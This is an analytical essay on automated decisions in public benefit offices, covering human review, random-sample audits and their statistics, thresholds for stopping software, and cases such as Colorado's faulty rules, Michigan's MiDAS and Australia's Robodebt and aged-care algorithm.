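Huq tells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. Nobody caught the mistake until one conscientious person looked into it. He accepts that the story is troubling but denies that it justifies a general right to a human decision. He points out that American constitutional law judges accuracy across a whole process, which must keep its overall level of error acceptable. The Supreme Court has avoided recognising a personal right to a true result even in death penalty cases.

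If accuracy is judged across the whole process, an office should use whichever decision maker errs less, and Huq thinks that will be software for many high-volume predictions. He gives Flint, Michigan, as an example of the opposite choice. In 2018 the city gave in to community pressure and dropped a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes, and the people who replaced it had a far lower hit rate.

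Huq also doubts that individual complaints can keep software in check, since the people affected may be "too erratic and uncertain a safeguard". He suggests frequent audits as one way to stop staff from relying complacently on the software.

People could enforce Huq's right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in court. He uses "well-calibrated" more loosely than statisticians do, to mean that a tool doesn't rely on flawed training data and otherwise meets common industry performance standards. He calls the proposal tentative, and the reference to industry standards looks weak. If every supplier's software misreads bonuses, software that misreads them meets the standard.

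He also thinks software should make decisions only where there is enough historical data, and he considers it unsuited to questions of cause or moral judgement. He counts welfare decisions as suitable, though a welfare office also has to judge, for example, whether someone had a good excuse for missing a deadline.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Many policies let a public agency use a risky algorithm as long as a person oversees it. Green (2021) argues that people are mostly unable to do this overseeing, so such policies legitimise faulty systems and let agencies and their suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm. If a reviewer at the benefit office signed the woman's refusal, the reviewer would have to answer for a payroll fault they didn't cause and probably couldn't see. Green's claim about what people can do rests on experiments with human overseers, so it is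 only as reliable as those experiments.

He proposes to move the main safeguard from the reviewer to the institution, in two stages. An agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public must then be able to review this justification, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. The benefit office would have to show, for example from a trial, how many wrong decisions its five reviewers catch when they spend 30 minutes on each difficult file.

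In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) repeat Green's warning and give the practice a name modelled on "greenwashing". They advise anyone told that a system has a "human in the loop" to ask what effect that person has and whether any work demonstrates it.

Approval before use can't reveal a fault that appears later, such as one caused by an employer changing how it reports bonuses. The post on The Volokh Conspiracy argues for continued testing. It proposes making error rates a central part of due process and requiring agencies to test for serious errors, because even large, well-funded agencies have no incentive to audit themselves.

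Two works apply similar reasoning to American civil courts. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) argue that due process must cover how courts achieve accuracy at scale, as well as opportunities for litigants "with the capacity to seize them". Engstrom, Marcus and Setzer (2026) expect active management by courts to be more accurate in many cases than leaving each side to make its own case, since in most cases now only one side has a lawyer. They warn that some of these methods may violate due process, while the constitution may require others. Neither work is about automated decisions, but a claimant with a refusal letter and no adviser is in much the same position as a tenant without a lawyer.

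### How many files to check

The basic way to check the system is to review a random sample of the decisions that no person saw, much like the returns that German tax offices pick at random. Decisions that drew complaints or had low confidence scores can't replace this sample, because they contain more errors than the rest.

Suppose the benefit office's reviewers handle the 1,000 decisions with the lowest confidence scores each month. The other 9,000 take effect without review, and 225 of them, or 2.5%, are wrong. The managers don't know this error rate and want to work out how many files they need to check to estimate it.

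The easiest case to work out is a sample with no errors at all. If a share p of the decisions is wrong, the chance that one randomly chosen file is right is 1 − p, and the chance that n files are all right is

(1 − p)^n.

The managers can ask how large p could be before a clean sample becomes implausible. Statisticians often draw the line at a 5% chance, which gives (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, near enough. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

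p ≈ 3/n.

After finding no errors in 300 files, the office can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1% or more, a sample of this size would contain no errors less than 5% of the time. There may still be errors, since a rate just under 1% would mean almost 90 wrong decisions a month.

The sample size needed hardly depends on the number of decisions, as long as that number is much larger than the sample. A national office with nine million unseen decisions would also need about 300 files, so auditing takes relatively little work for large programmes.

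The formula assumes that reviewers judge every sampled file correctly. If they notice only 80% of errors, a clean sample of 300 shows only that the error rate is below about 1.25%. False alarms distort the result more. Suppose the same reviewers also wrongly overturn 5% of correct decisions. Among 300 files with seven or eight real errors, they would find about six and also report about 15 correct decisions as errors. The office would think that 7% of its decisions were wrong, when the true figure is 2.5%. A second reviewer therefore has to confirm each reported error, which takes only about ten more hours.

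The reviewers can't tell whether a payroll figure is right by rereading the file, so they must also phone the employer or the claimant, which could easily double the time each file takes.

### What the sample would reveal

Suppose the office does all this and finds eight errors in 300 files, or 2.7%. The 95% range runs from about 1.2% to 5.2%, or roughly 100 to 470 wrong decisions a month among the 9,000. This is too imprecise for a manager to tell whether the error rate has fallen since last month. After a year, the office would have checked 3,600 files and found about 90 errors, and the range would narrow to between 2% and 3%.

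A single month's sample is much better at finding faults that many cases share. The woman's case has only a one-in-30 chance of being in it, but if the bonus problem affects 60 of the 9,000 decisions, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 87%. This is the best argument for auditing, because reviewers can find the fault even if her case isn't in the sample.

The office can also break the errors down by group. Suppose a tenth of the unseen decisions concern self-employed people and 12% of those are wrong. The sample would contain about 30 self-employed claimants, and they might well account for four of the eight errors, with the other four spread among the remaining 270 claimants. If errors were equally likely in both groups, at least four of the eight would fall among the self-employed in only about one in 200 samples, so the office would have good reason to investigate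 how the software treats self-employed income.

Sampling gives less precise results for small groups. If the reviewers found no errors in the 30 files from self-employed people, the 3/n rule would show only that the group's error rate was below about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% would require 300 files from the group, which would take at least another 150 hours.

The office may also have no record of which claimants belong to the groups that matter most. In 1973, ACUS asked agencies to find out how far claimants' resources, social status and access to representation affect their results. The benefit office probably doesn't record who had help with the form. Managers must also choose which kind of error to compare, as Amsterdam had to.

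### When the office should stop the software

Measuring an error rate is of little use unless the office acts on it. The office can decide in advance what error rate will require it to stop using the software for some or all decisions. If it sets the limit after seeing the results, managers who have paid for the software will be tempted to dismiss a high rate as an exception.

The threshold has to allow for chance. The table shows how often a monthly sample of 300 would set off each of two possible triggers, at 12 errors and at 16.

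| True error rate | Errors expected in 300 files | Chance of 12 or more | Chance of 16 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 2.5% | 7.5 | 8% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 15 | 82% | 43% |
| 8% | 24 | 99.8% | 97% |

With the lower trigger, the office would stop the software about once a year even though nothing had changed. The higher trigger would almost never cause a false alarm, but in any one month it would miss a doubling of the error rate more often than not. As a compromise, the office could reasonably take a second sample at 12 errors and stop the software at 16.

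Stopping everything would hurt claimants too. The five reviewers can decide 1,500 claims a month, so 8,500 people would be waiting by the end of the first month. Suspending one part of the system would usually be better. If 1,000 of the month's claimants are self-employed and the office refuses a fifth of them, reviewers could take over all 200 refusals in 100 hours while awards continued automatically.

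Managers also need to know how often their own staff are wrong. If caseworkers err in 6% of cases and the software errs in 5%, replacing the software with caseworkers slightly raises the error rate, as Huq would point out. An office that sets a threshold without auditing its human decisions may be comparing the software with an ideal caseworker.

### Publishing the results

An office that audits itself can understate its errors. Mashaw described quality reviewers at the American disability appeals office who noted only relatively clear errors. This fits his view that clear errors matter most, but a low published error rate could then reflect lenient reviewers rather than accurate decisions. An office that audits itself should therefore publish what it counts as an error, the sample size, the results by group and the faults it has fixed.

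Outsiders can find problems that insiders missed or preferred not to look for. The Volokh Conspiracy describes the Forensic Statistical Tool, a program that New York's medical examiner used to interpret complex DNA mixtures. The government kept the code secret until a federal judge ordered its disclosure. Outside experts then found serious flaws, and the office stopped using the program.

The same post discusses a federal lawsuit in Minnesota alleging that a private insurer used an AI model with a known error rate of 90% to override doctors' decisions on care for elderly patients. The author knew of no independent research on the model's performance. A published random sample would show whether the allegation is fair. If the figure came only from refusals that patients had appealed, for example, it would reveal little about the other refusals.

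### The person the sample misses

The main objection is that an audit does nothing for most of the people the office has wronged. The woman has a 29 in 30 chance of being left out of the sample, and she has no right to be included. ACUS accepts this in *Recommendation 2021-10* (2021), which describes quality assurance systems as "not primarily concerned with error correction in individual cases". An office could publish excellent figures while she loses her home without having had a chance to speak to anyone.

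Greenberg (1984), an administrative law judge who heard disability appeals, raised the objection in *Mashaw, Bureaucratic Justice*, a review of Mashaw's 1983 book. Mashaw had called the agency's internal management "a promising form of administrative justice", which Greenberg called "preposterous". Mashaw had also dismissed lawyers' usual concerns as a "sure instinct for the capillary", since most claims never reached an appeal. Greenberg replied that appeals had grown and that judges were granting benefits in more than 53% of the cases they reviewed. He didn't treat this figure as an error rate, because he thought the judges applied different standards from the officials who made the first decisions. Still, the hearing mattered a lot to the people who got one.

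Greenberg also objected that good management can't make up for a bad law. An audit compares decisions with the rules, so it will pass a harsh decision that follows a harsh rule. In the Dutch childcare scandal, auditors who took the law and officials' practice as given could have reported few errors.

Claimants may also want something an audit can't supply. Mashaw distinguished three models of administrative justice: bureaucratic rationality, professional treatment and moral judgment. Sampling decisions serves the first model well but does very little for the other two. Daly, in *In Defence of Mashaw's Administrative Justice Models*, suggests automation has shown that people sometimes expect professional treatment and moral judgment even from officials who are neither trained professionals nor judges.

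Supporters can reply that an audit leads to a remedy if the office corrects every case with the same fault. Once reviewers have found one bonus counted as monthly pay, the office can search its records for claimants whose pay jumped for a single month, recalculate their claims and pay what it owes, even if none of them has complained. If the fault began a year ago, this could reach 720 people, while review on request would have reached about 72 if one in ten had asked.

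Before an office corrects many decisions at once, it should decide whether to reclaim any overpayments the search uncovers, since doing so could push families into debt for the office's mistake. Back payments come too late for a tenant who has already been evicted, so the office may owe compensation as well as the missing benefit. A search for cases that share a cause will miss isolated errors.

Another reply is that a hearing can miss errors that an audit would catch. In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) argues that programmers inevitably change rules when they turn them into code, in ways that courts and the public can't review. An appeal officer who sees one refusal may correct it without noticing that the software misapplies the rule to everybody. Citron claims only that quality control can "partially replace" the protections that automation has weakened, which seems about right.

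### Sharing the reviewers' time

The two approaches fit together well in principle. ACUS's definition in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* covers problems in individual cases and in the system, so an office that finds eight wrong decisions in its sample should correct all eight and tell the people concerned. The office can also use complaints to decide what to look for. If three people in a month mention a bonus, reviewers can check the sample for the same problem and see how many others have it but haven't complained.

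It is harder to decide when the review should happen. The disability appeals office that Mashaw studied avoided delay by reviewing decisions only after they had taken effect, when it was too late to correct wrong awards. Mashaw doubted that the time saved was worth it. The benefit office could send out the sampled awards at once and hold the sampled refusals until a reviewer had checked them, so that nobody would wait longer for money the software had already granted.

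The audit does compete with other reviews for staff time, though. After the least confident files and the requests, reviewers have 150 hours a month left, enough to audit 300 sampled files at half an hour each. If they spend an hour on each file so that they can ring employers, the audit needs 300 hours, and the office would have to stop reviewing 300 of the least confident files. If it took those from the less doubtful half, where 15% of decisions are wrong, reviewers would correct 36 fewer errors and spoil about 13 fewer right decisions, leaving about 23 more people a month with a wrong decision.

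Finding and repairing the bonus fault would spare 60 people a month, which more than makes up for this. In a year without such a fault, the office would leave about 280 more wrong decisions standing to confirm that its software was working normally. It could reduce the sample after several good months, but would then take longer to notice the next fault.

When the office is short of staff, managers will probably cut the audit first. The law requires them to answer requests for review, and waiting claimants will call, but nobody will complain about a skipped audit. A public body that approves a system under Green's scheme could guard against this by making a minimum number of audit hours a condition of approval.

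## Can the rules be written completely in advance?

A routing table can easily cover every combination of its own conditions. The benefit office's three yes-or-no questions gave eight rows. Twenty questions would give 2^20, or 1,048,576, and at 10,000 decisions a month the office would need almost nine years to see each row once, even if no two files had the same answers. It can still cover them all with a final rule that sends any file the other rules miss to a reviewer.

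Foreseeing every fact that matters is much harder. Suppose the office refuses two women without children, and in both files the application and the payroll record show £1,950. One has had a pay rise and really is over the limit. The other had a bonus and copied the figure from her payslip. Both files fall into row 4, so a rule that uses only the three questions must send both to a reviewer, along with the other 1,148 files in the row, or send neither. A question about one-off payments would separate them, but somebody has to think of it, and the office has to hold the answer.

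### What a 1986 program left to people

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes an attempt to turn most of the 1981 Act, which defines who is a British citizen, into rules that a computer could run. The team at Imperial College London wrote each provision in the form "A if B and C". For example, a person acquires citizenship if she was born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect and a parent was then a citizen or settled there.

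Sadri, a student working without legal help, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in July and August 1983. A small computer ran about 150 of the rules, and the team estimated that the complete Act would need about 500. The program prompted the user for any facts it needed, such as a father's date of birth, and could list the rules behind its answer. The approach worked well because citizenship depends mostly on concrete facts, such as where and when somebody was born.

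The Act also doesn't define phrases such as "good character" and "reasonable excuse", and the team left these for people to judge. The program treated the condition as met and included it in the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." One clause allows the Secretary of State to extend a 12-month limit to six years in special circumstances. The team wrote a second rule for this that applied only if he had decided to extend the limit.

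A benefit office could route claims the same way. Software would settle everything that depends on hard facts and send the file to a person whenever its answer still contained an "if". This would take little of reviewers' time if few claims depended on a vague phrase, but if the law required good character of every claimant, every file would go to a reviewer.

Missing facts were harder to handle. In most places, the program treated anything it couldn't show to be true as false. But the Act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the country is a citizen unless somebody shows otherwise. Under the program's usual treatment, a baby with unknown parents would have had no qualifying parent and so would not have been a citizen, the opposite of the Act's presumption. The team avoided this by putting the question to the user. Routing rules can go wrong in the same way. If a blank in the disability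 field counts as "no", a rule that protects disabled claimants will miss those whose disability the office hasn't recorded.

Sergot and colleagues couldn't write the rules correctly at the first attempt, either. A late section of the Act makes some children legitimate when their parents marry, so they had to change every rule that mentioned a parent. They saw no alternative to trial and error for existing legislation, and they had chosen an easy law, which was fairly self-contained and had no court rulings on it yet. They also found a case that the drafters seem to have missed. The Act has no provision for withdrawing an abandoned child's citizenship if her parents turn up later and neither was a citizen or settled in the country.

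### How rules come to miss cases

Vague words are the best-known reason that rules are incomplete. H. L. A. Hart, a British legal philosopher, wrote of the "open texture" of law. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers a car, but it is debatable whether it covers a bicycle or a toy car. A routing rule that sends "vulnerable" claimants to a reviewer has the same problem. The office can replace the word with a list, such as a child, a disability or an age over 75, but the list will leave out a woman who has just fled a violent partner.

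Exceptions are hard to code completely when they have exceptions of their own. Citron gives the example of American food stamps, which unemployed adults without children can receive for only three months, with six exceptions that refer to other exceptions, which refer to still others. She warns that programmers may be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the rest. A routing rule that sends everyone with a possible exception to a caseworker would depend on the same incomplete list, so people whose exceptions were left out would look like anyone else whose three months were up.

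Programmers can also make mistakes when they turn law into forms and code. In 2005, Florida's online benefits application made people choose their status from a menu with no option for a relative applying on behalf of a child. State law entitled such relatives to apply, but according to Citron, eligibility workers couldn't override the form because there was no other way to apply. Even a rule to send every grandmother's application to a caseworker would have sent none, because no file could record that the applicant was a grandmother.

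Rules that are right when an office writes them can also become wrong later. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018, penalises job seekers who repeatedly miss appointments or applications without a reasonable excuse. The law used to oblige decision makers to cancel or cut payments in such cases. Legislation passed in 2022 required a person to consider the job seeker's circumstances first, but the software kept cancelling payments. AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled* puts the number affected between April 2022 and July 2024 at 964. Information Age's *Not lawful* gives a total of 1,009, which includes 45 cancellations under another section of the law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about the federal government, covers the problem in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework: when the law is changed but the system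 isn't*.

This was partly another case of treating a blank as a "no". According to InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*, the software cancelled payments when the file recorded no reasonable excuse. External lawyers working on a separate issue alerted the department in September 2023, and it took ten months to pause the cancellations. An office could guard against this by linking each rule to the section of law it applies and sending the affected files to people as soon as that section changes.

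Finally, people adapt to rules. Applicants may keep their claims just under a known threshold, as the German tax authorities fear. Staff adapt too, and Citron reports that eligibility workers in Colorado had to enter fictitious data to get round errors in the state's benefits software. That may have helped the claimants, but any rule that later relied on those fields would have been applied to false data.

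### Colorado's nine hundred wrong rules

Colorado launched its benefits system in September 2004. State programmers wrote the eligibility rules into tables, and a private company built the rules engine that applied them. By April 2007, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system, according to Citron. One denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another denied it to pregnant women. Some rules wrongly granted benefits, such as food stamps for students who didn't work the required 20 hours a week.

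The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions, up to 11,000 a month. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%. State auditors found at least one error in 72% of a sample of food stamp applications and in 41% of a sample of Medicaid cases. The error rates and the auditors' figures probably count different things, since an application can contain an error that doesn't change the outcome much.

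None of the benefit office's routing criteria would reliably have found these faults. A cancer patient's file could be complete, with matching income figures and a familiar kind of claim, and the decision would still be wrong because the rule was wrong. Eligibility workers were already reviewing the system's recommendations and issuing the final decisions. Newspapers wrote about the cancer rule in 2005, but the state did not correct it until March 2007.

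### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud. According to Government Technology, it worked without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015. Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin whose part-time job paid her every two weeks. The state wanted weekly figures, so she halved each payment. Her employer reported different weekly amounts, and the software classified this as fraud without any human review. It took her a year and a half to win her case.

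MiDAS in effect applied the benefit office's mismatch rule, except that a difference between figures could lead straight to an accusation of fraud instead of a review. Comparing figures can show that one of them is wrong, but not that somebody meant to cheat.

The error rates come from the state's own reviews. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases, and that 93% of the findings the state had rechecked by then were wrong. Michigan's Talent Investment Agency then reported a fuller review in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covering 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and hadn't appealed.

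| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The findings that involved a person were wrong about half as often, but still nearly half the time. The agency didn't choose at random which cases to give investigators, so this isn't a fair test of what they added. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the claimant owed nothing. According to Michigan's Talent Investment Agency, most of these people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud.

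Many of the mistakes came from averaging wages. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency gave interim results for 14,454 cases that had involved staff. It had reversed 6,872 of them, and in 72% of these it had originally averaged the wages an employer reported for a whole quarter. Suppose a claimant earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost her job and then claimed benefits. Averaging makes it look as though she earned about $460 in every week of her claim. Since staff had been involved in all of these cases, routing them to a person was not enough, and the agency had to stop averaging.

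In August 2015 the state stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone, and in 2017 it said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) says about 40,000 people were wrongly accused and waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

### Robodebt and the reforms since

Australia's Robodebt scheme also relied on averages. It spread people's annual income evenly over the year and compared the result with what they had declared each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, loses her job, and correctly declares no income while she claims benefits from January to June. Her annual income is A$26,000, or A$1,000 a fortnight on average, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. Better routing could not have made this use of averaging lawful. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports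 that the Royal Commission, a public inquiry, found in 2023 that it did not comply with social security law.

The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations, including consistent legal rules for automation in government services. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, the government did not task its Attorney-General with developing a framework until 2026. The information commissioner had found in January that just four of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions disclosed that they did so.

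Parliament has meanwhile extended automation to decisions that rules handle badly. Weisenberger's *Robodebt encore* (2026) reported in August that a bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme had passed. The bill allows computers to make "evaluative determinations". The definition, quoted by iTnews, includes exercising a discretion and making an evaluative judgement, which German administrative law reserves for officials. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that automated decisions under the bill would be harder to review. A rival bill from Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, would generally prohibit automating discretionary judgements, according to the machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). Chaney's bill was still before parliament in September.

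The fiercest dispute is over Australia's funding of home care for older people. Since November 2025, an assessor has interviewed each applicant and entered the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, whose algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels. These range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. Assessors can't change a level they think is wrong. The government removed that power, against expert advice, to treat thousands of people consistently. By mid-2026, people had requested internal reviews of 834 decisions.

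The Senate passed a bill that would require the tool to support assessors' professional judgement, not replace it, but the bill had not passed the lower house when iTnews reported on it. In October 2026 the ombudsman also recommended letting assessors override the algorithm, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. Ministers promised to consider the ombudsman's report and said an independent review would appear in the first half of 2027.

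### What it costs to catch the rest

Suppose the benefit office's mismatch rule takes priority in row 7. The written rules then send 1,250 files a month to reviewers, which takes 625 of their 750 hours. If error rates don't vary among kinds of refusal or among kinds of award, 325 of the month's 500 wrong decisions are in the other 8,750 files. The true number would probably be lower, because files with conflicting figures should contain more errors than most. The table sets out five ways to look for errors in the 8,750 files, with assumed numbers.

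| Remedy | Assumption | Extra files a month | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default to a person | All of row 6, which no rule covers, goes to reviewers | 2,250 | 1,125 |
| Free-text field | One in 50 of the other 8,750 claimants uses it | 175 | 88 |
| Official's power to pull a case | Staff pull 50 files | 50 | 25 |
| Study of overturned decisions | 100 decisions, 15 minutes each | 0 | 25 |
| Language model that flags unusual files | It flags 40% of the wrong decisions and 1% of the right ones | 214 | 107 |

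Sending every file that no rule covers to a person is the most obvious remedy and the most expensive. It wouldn't help the woman with the bonus, because the quick-refusal rule in row 4 covers her file. Payments can also stall when far more cases need a person than staff can handle, as later happened in Michigan. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, the state had about 800,000 open fraud investigations in December 2022 and hadn't made payments in nearly 80% of them.

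A free-text field like the German one lets people report facts that nobody foresaw. Martin could have written that she was paid every two weeks and had halved the amount, and an official might have settled the matter in minutes. But some people who use the field will have nothing useful to add.

An official can pull a case only if she knows about it. At the benefit office, nobody sees the 8,750 files, so staff would pull the few they happened to hear about on the phone. In Australian aged care, an assessor has already interviewed every applicant, so letting her override the tool would take hardly any extra time. The government's worry about consistency is fair, since one assessor may use the power weekly and another never. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which summarises a Guardian report, describes a weaker arrangement in which assessors refer wrong results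 to the department. The ombudsman doubted that this would be enough. It would probably be better to let assessors change the result and make them write down why, so that auditors can look for odd patterns.

Those written reasons would also help with the fourth remedy, in which the office studies overturned decisions and revises its rules. This is the easiest way to find a fault that many cases share, as Michigan's averaging shows. It works only if the office repairs the fault, and Colorado took years to make some repairs. Rules also become harder to revise as they multiply. Sergot and colleagues found that with hundreds of rules, even a minor change could force a major restructuring.

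### Language models as routers

A language model could check the whole file, including letters and free text, for anything unusual. Nobody would have to list the unusual circumstances beforehand, so in theory this handles unforeseen cases better than any written rule. If the woman's payslips are in her file, a model might flag the word "bonus" without a rule about bonuses.

There is very little evidence yet that AI systems in benefit offices can detect cases that the rules don't fit. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues) describes understaffed American state agencies experimenting with AI for benefits. One agency claimed that its system "taught itself all of the [state's] eligibility rules", but a system can learn every rule and still miss such cases. Studies of deferral, such as *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, deal with a related but different task.

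The time reviewers need depends mostly on how often the model flags correct decisions. In the table's example it flags 130 wrong decisions and 84 right ones, and the reviews take 107 hours. If it flagged 4% of the right decisions instead of 1%, reviewers would get 467 files and need about 234 hours, almost twice the hours they have left. A model might also flag files because they contain foreign payslips or unfamiliar family arrangements, and then immigrants would wait longer for their money. The office can test for both problems by running the model on a random set of past files that reviewers have checked thoroughly.

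The model can't detect what isn't in the file. If the payroll feed supplies one monthly total and the woman hasn't sent her payslips, her file looks the same as that of anyone who earns £1,950. It would help more to have the employer report bonuses separately, or to ask claimants about them on the form.

### The errors that no rule caught

An office can find out whether its written rules are complete enough by measuring the error rate among the files that no rule sent to a reviewer. In the example, that rate is 325 out of 8,750, or 3.7%. The office wouldn't know this figure, but it could estimate it from a random sample. The 125 spare hours would be enough to review 250 files, which would contain about nine errors.

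The office should measure the error rates for refusals and awards separately. On the earlier figures for reviewers' accuracy, review helps only where more than 5.9% of decisions are wrong. The error rate across all the remaining files is 3.7%, so reviewing all of them would do more harm than good. But the rate is 20% among the 1,150 refusals in row 4 and 1.25% among the 7,600 awards. On those figures, the office should not review these awards, but the refusals are worth reviewing if it can find the hours.

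The causes of the errors matter as much as their number. If most errors come from one-off payments, the office can write a rule for those payments, and the supporters of written rules are right that a list can improve until it is good enough. If nine errors have nine different causes, another rule would catch almost none of next month's errors, and the office should instead spend the time on the free-text field and on answering requests.

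Measurements of this kind are rare. One is a review of Michigan's 40,195 computer-only findings, which found that 85% didn't stand up, but it covered only people the software had accused. The ombudsman's investigation of Australian aged care didn't measure the algorithm's clinical accuracy and recommended an independent evaluation, according to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026). Experts could reassess a random sample of applicants without seeing the algorithm's result. Until somebody does this, neither the ministers nor their critics can say how often an assessor would need to overrule the algorithm.

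## Do reviewers correct the machine's mistakes?

Even if experts measured how often Australia's aged care algorithm is wrong, assessors who can overrule it might leave its mistakes uncorrected and change results that were right. The benefit office's calculations have mostly assumed that reviewers correct 80% of wrong decisions and wrongly change 5% of right ones. Researchers have tested people on similar work for years, and most of those people seem to have done worse than that.

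### Two opposite mistakes

Automation bias causes two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In an error of commission, the person follows the machine's wrong advice. A reviewer at the benefit office makes an error of omission if she skims a file that the software marked as routine and never opens the payroll record. She makes an error of commission if she signs the refusal of the woman's claim because the software recommended it, even though a payslip in the file is marked "bonus".

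*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey traced over-reliance on automation to how people divide their attention. Laziness is probably not the main cause. Someone watching several things will look least often at the one that has always been right. This is usually a sensible use of time, so the habit is hard to break.

People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they override advice that is right. False alarms often put people off a tool, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026). In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) noticed that researchers had mostly studied automation bias in tasks with a knowable answer, such as finding a fault in a machine, and aversion in forecasts of what people will do. If this pattern holds, the benefit office's reviewers are more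 likely to trust the software too much than too little, because most claims depend on facts such as last month's pay.

Automation bias lowers the detection rate, d, and aversion raises the false-overturn rate, f. A reviewer who approves every decision has a d and an f of zero. One who overturns a random third of the files has a d and an f of one third, and she introduces more errors than she corrects unless the software is wrong more than half the time. The important test is whether reviewers overturn wrong decisions much more often than right ones.

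### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Suppose an unusual jump in pay appears in 80% of wrong refusals and 10% of right ones. If 200 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, a reviewer will see the jump in 160 wrong refusals and 80 right ones, so two-thirds of the refusals with a jump are wrong. If only 50 are wrong, she will see it in 40 wrong refusals and 95 right ones, so about 30% of the refusals with a jump are wrong. If only 10 are wrong, she will see it in 8 wrong refusals and 99 right ones, and the share falls to about 7%.

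The jump in pay separates right from wrong refusals as well as before, but a reviewer who goes by experience will learn to ignore it. Her d and f then both fall, because she overturns fewer refusals, right or wrong. The office's break-even calculation treated both rates as fixed, but they probably change with the share of wrong decisions in her queue. Boredom makes this worse, since few people read the ninetieth correct file in a row as carefully as the first.

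If better software halves the office's errors, reviewers may catch a smaller share of those that remain. Sending them the most doubtful files counters this, because more of the decisions they see are wrong. Reviewers can also check a warning sign before overturning a decision. In the batch with 50 wrong refusals, 135 calls to employers would uncover 40 mistakes without overturning any correct decisions.

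### Defendants, families and job applicants

Green's case against relying on human oversight draws on experiments like his own. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited people online to predict defendants' behaviour with the help of a risk score. The participants' changes to the score added a racial difference. They were 36.4% more likely to go above the score when the defendant was black than when the defendant was white, and 21.5% less likely to go below it. In a follow-up, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) urged researchers to study how people and algorithms work together instead of testing only the model.

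Real judges don't necessarily do better. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again and recommended release or detention. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason, and they overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

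To evaluate these overrides, the economists had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, which nobody can observe. They relied on cases being assigned almost at random, to whichever judge was on shift. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the behaviour of those defendants gave a good estimate for the whole group. The economists then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that lenient judges didn't look worse just for releasing more people.

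The judges' overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested by 2.4 percentage points. The judges released 83% of defendants, so out of every 100 defendants, about two more who would miss court or be arrested went free. Since the number released was the same, about two more who would have done neither stayed in jail. When they overrode the algorithm, about 90% of the judges did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than random. Angelova and colleagues published the paper in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, with the same main findings.

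The method can't split the result into d and f, but it establishes that the typical judge's wrong overrides outnumbered the right ones. New arrests are a flawed measure because they partly depend on whom the police choose to arrest, although the results were similar across defendants of different races and when only missed court dates were counted. The judges also had little chance to learn anything new. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which tended to last less than five minutes and rarely included a question to the defendant.

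Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had more information to work with. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which families the county should investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 and flagged the riskiest families for mandatory investigation, which a worker could skip only with a supervisor's approval. The county later found that a fault had filled in some families' histories with zeros, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with what the workers did, using data on 11,802 referrals.

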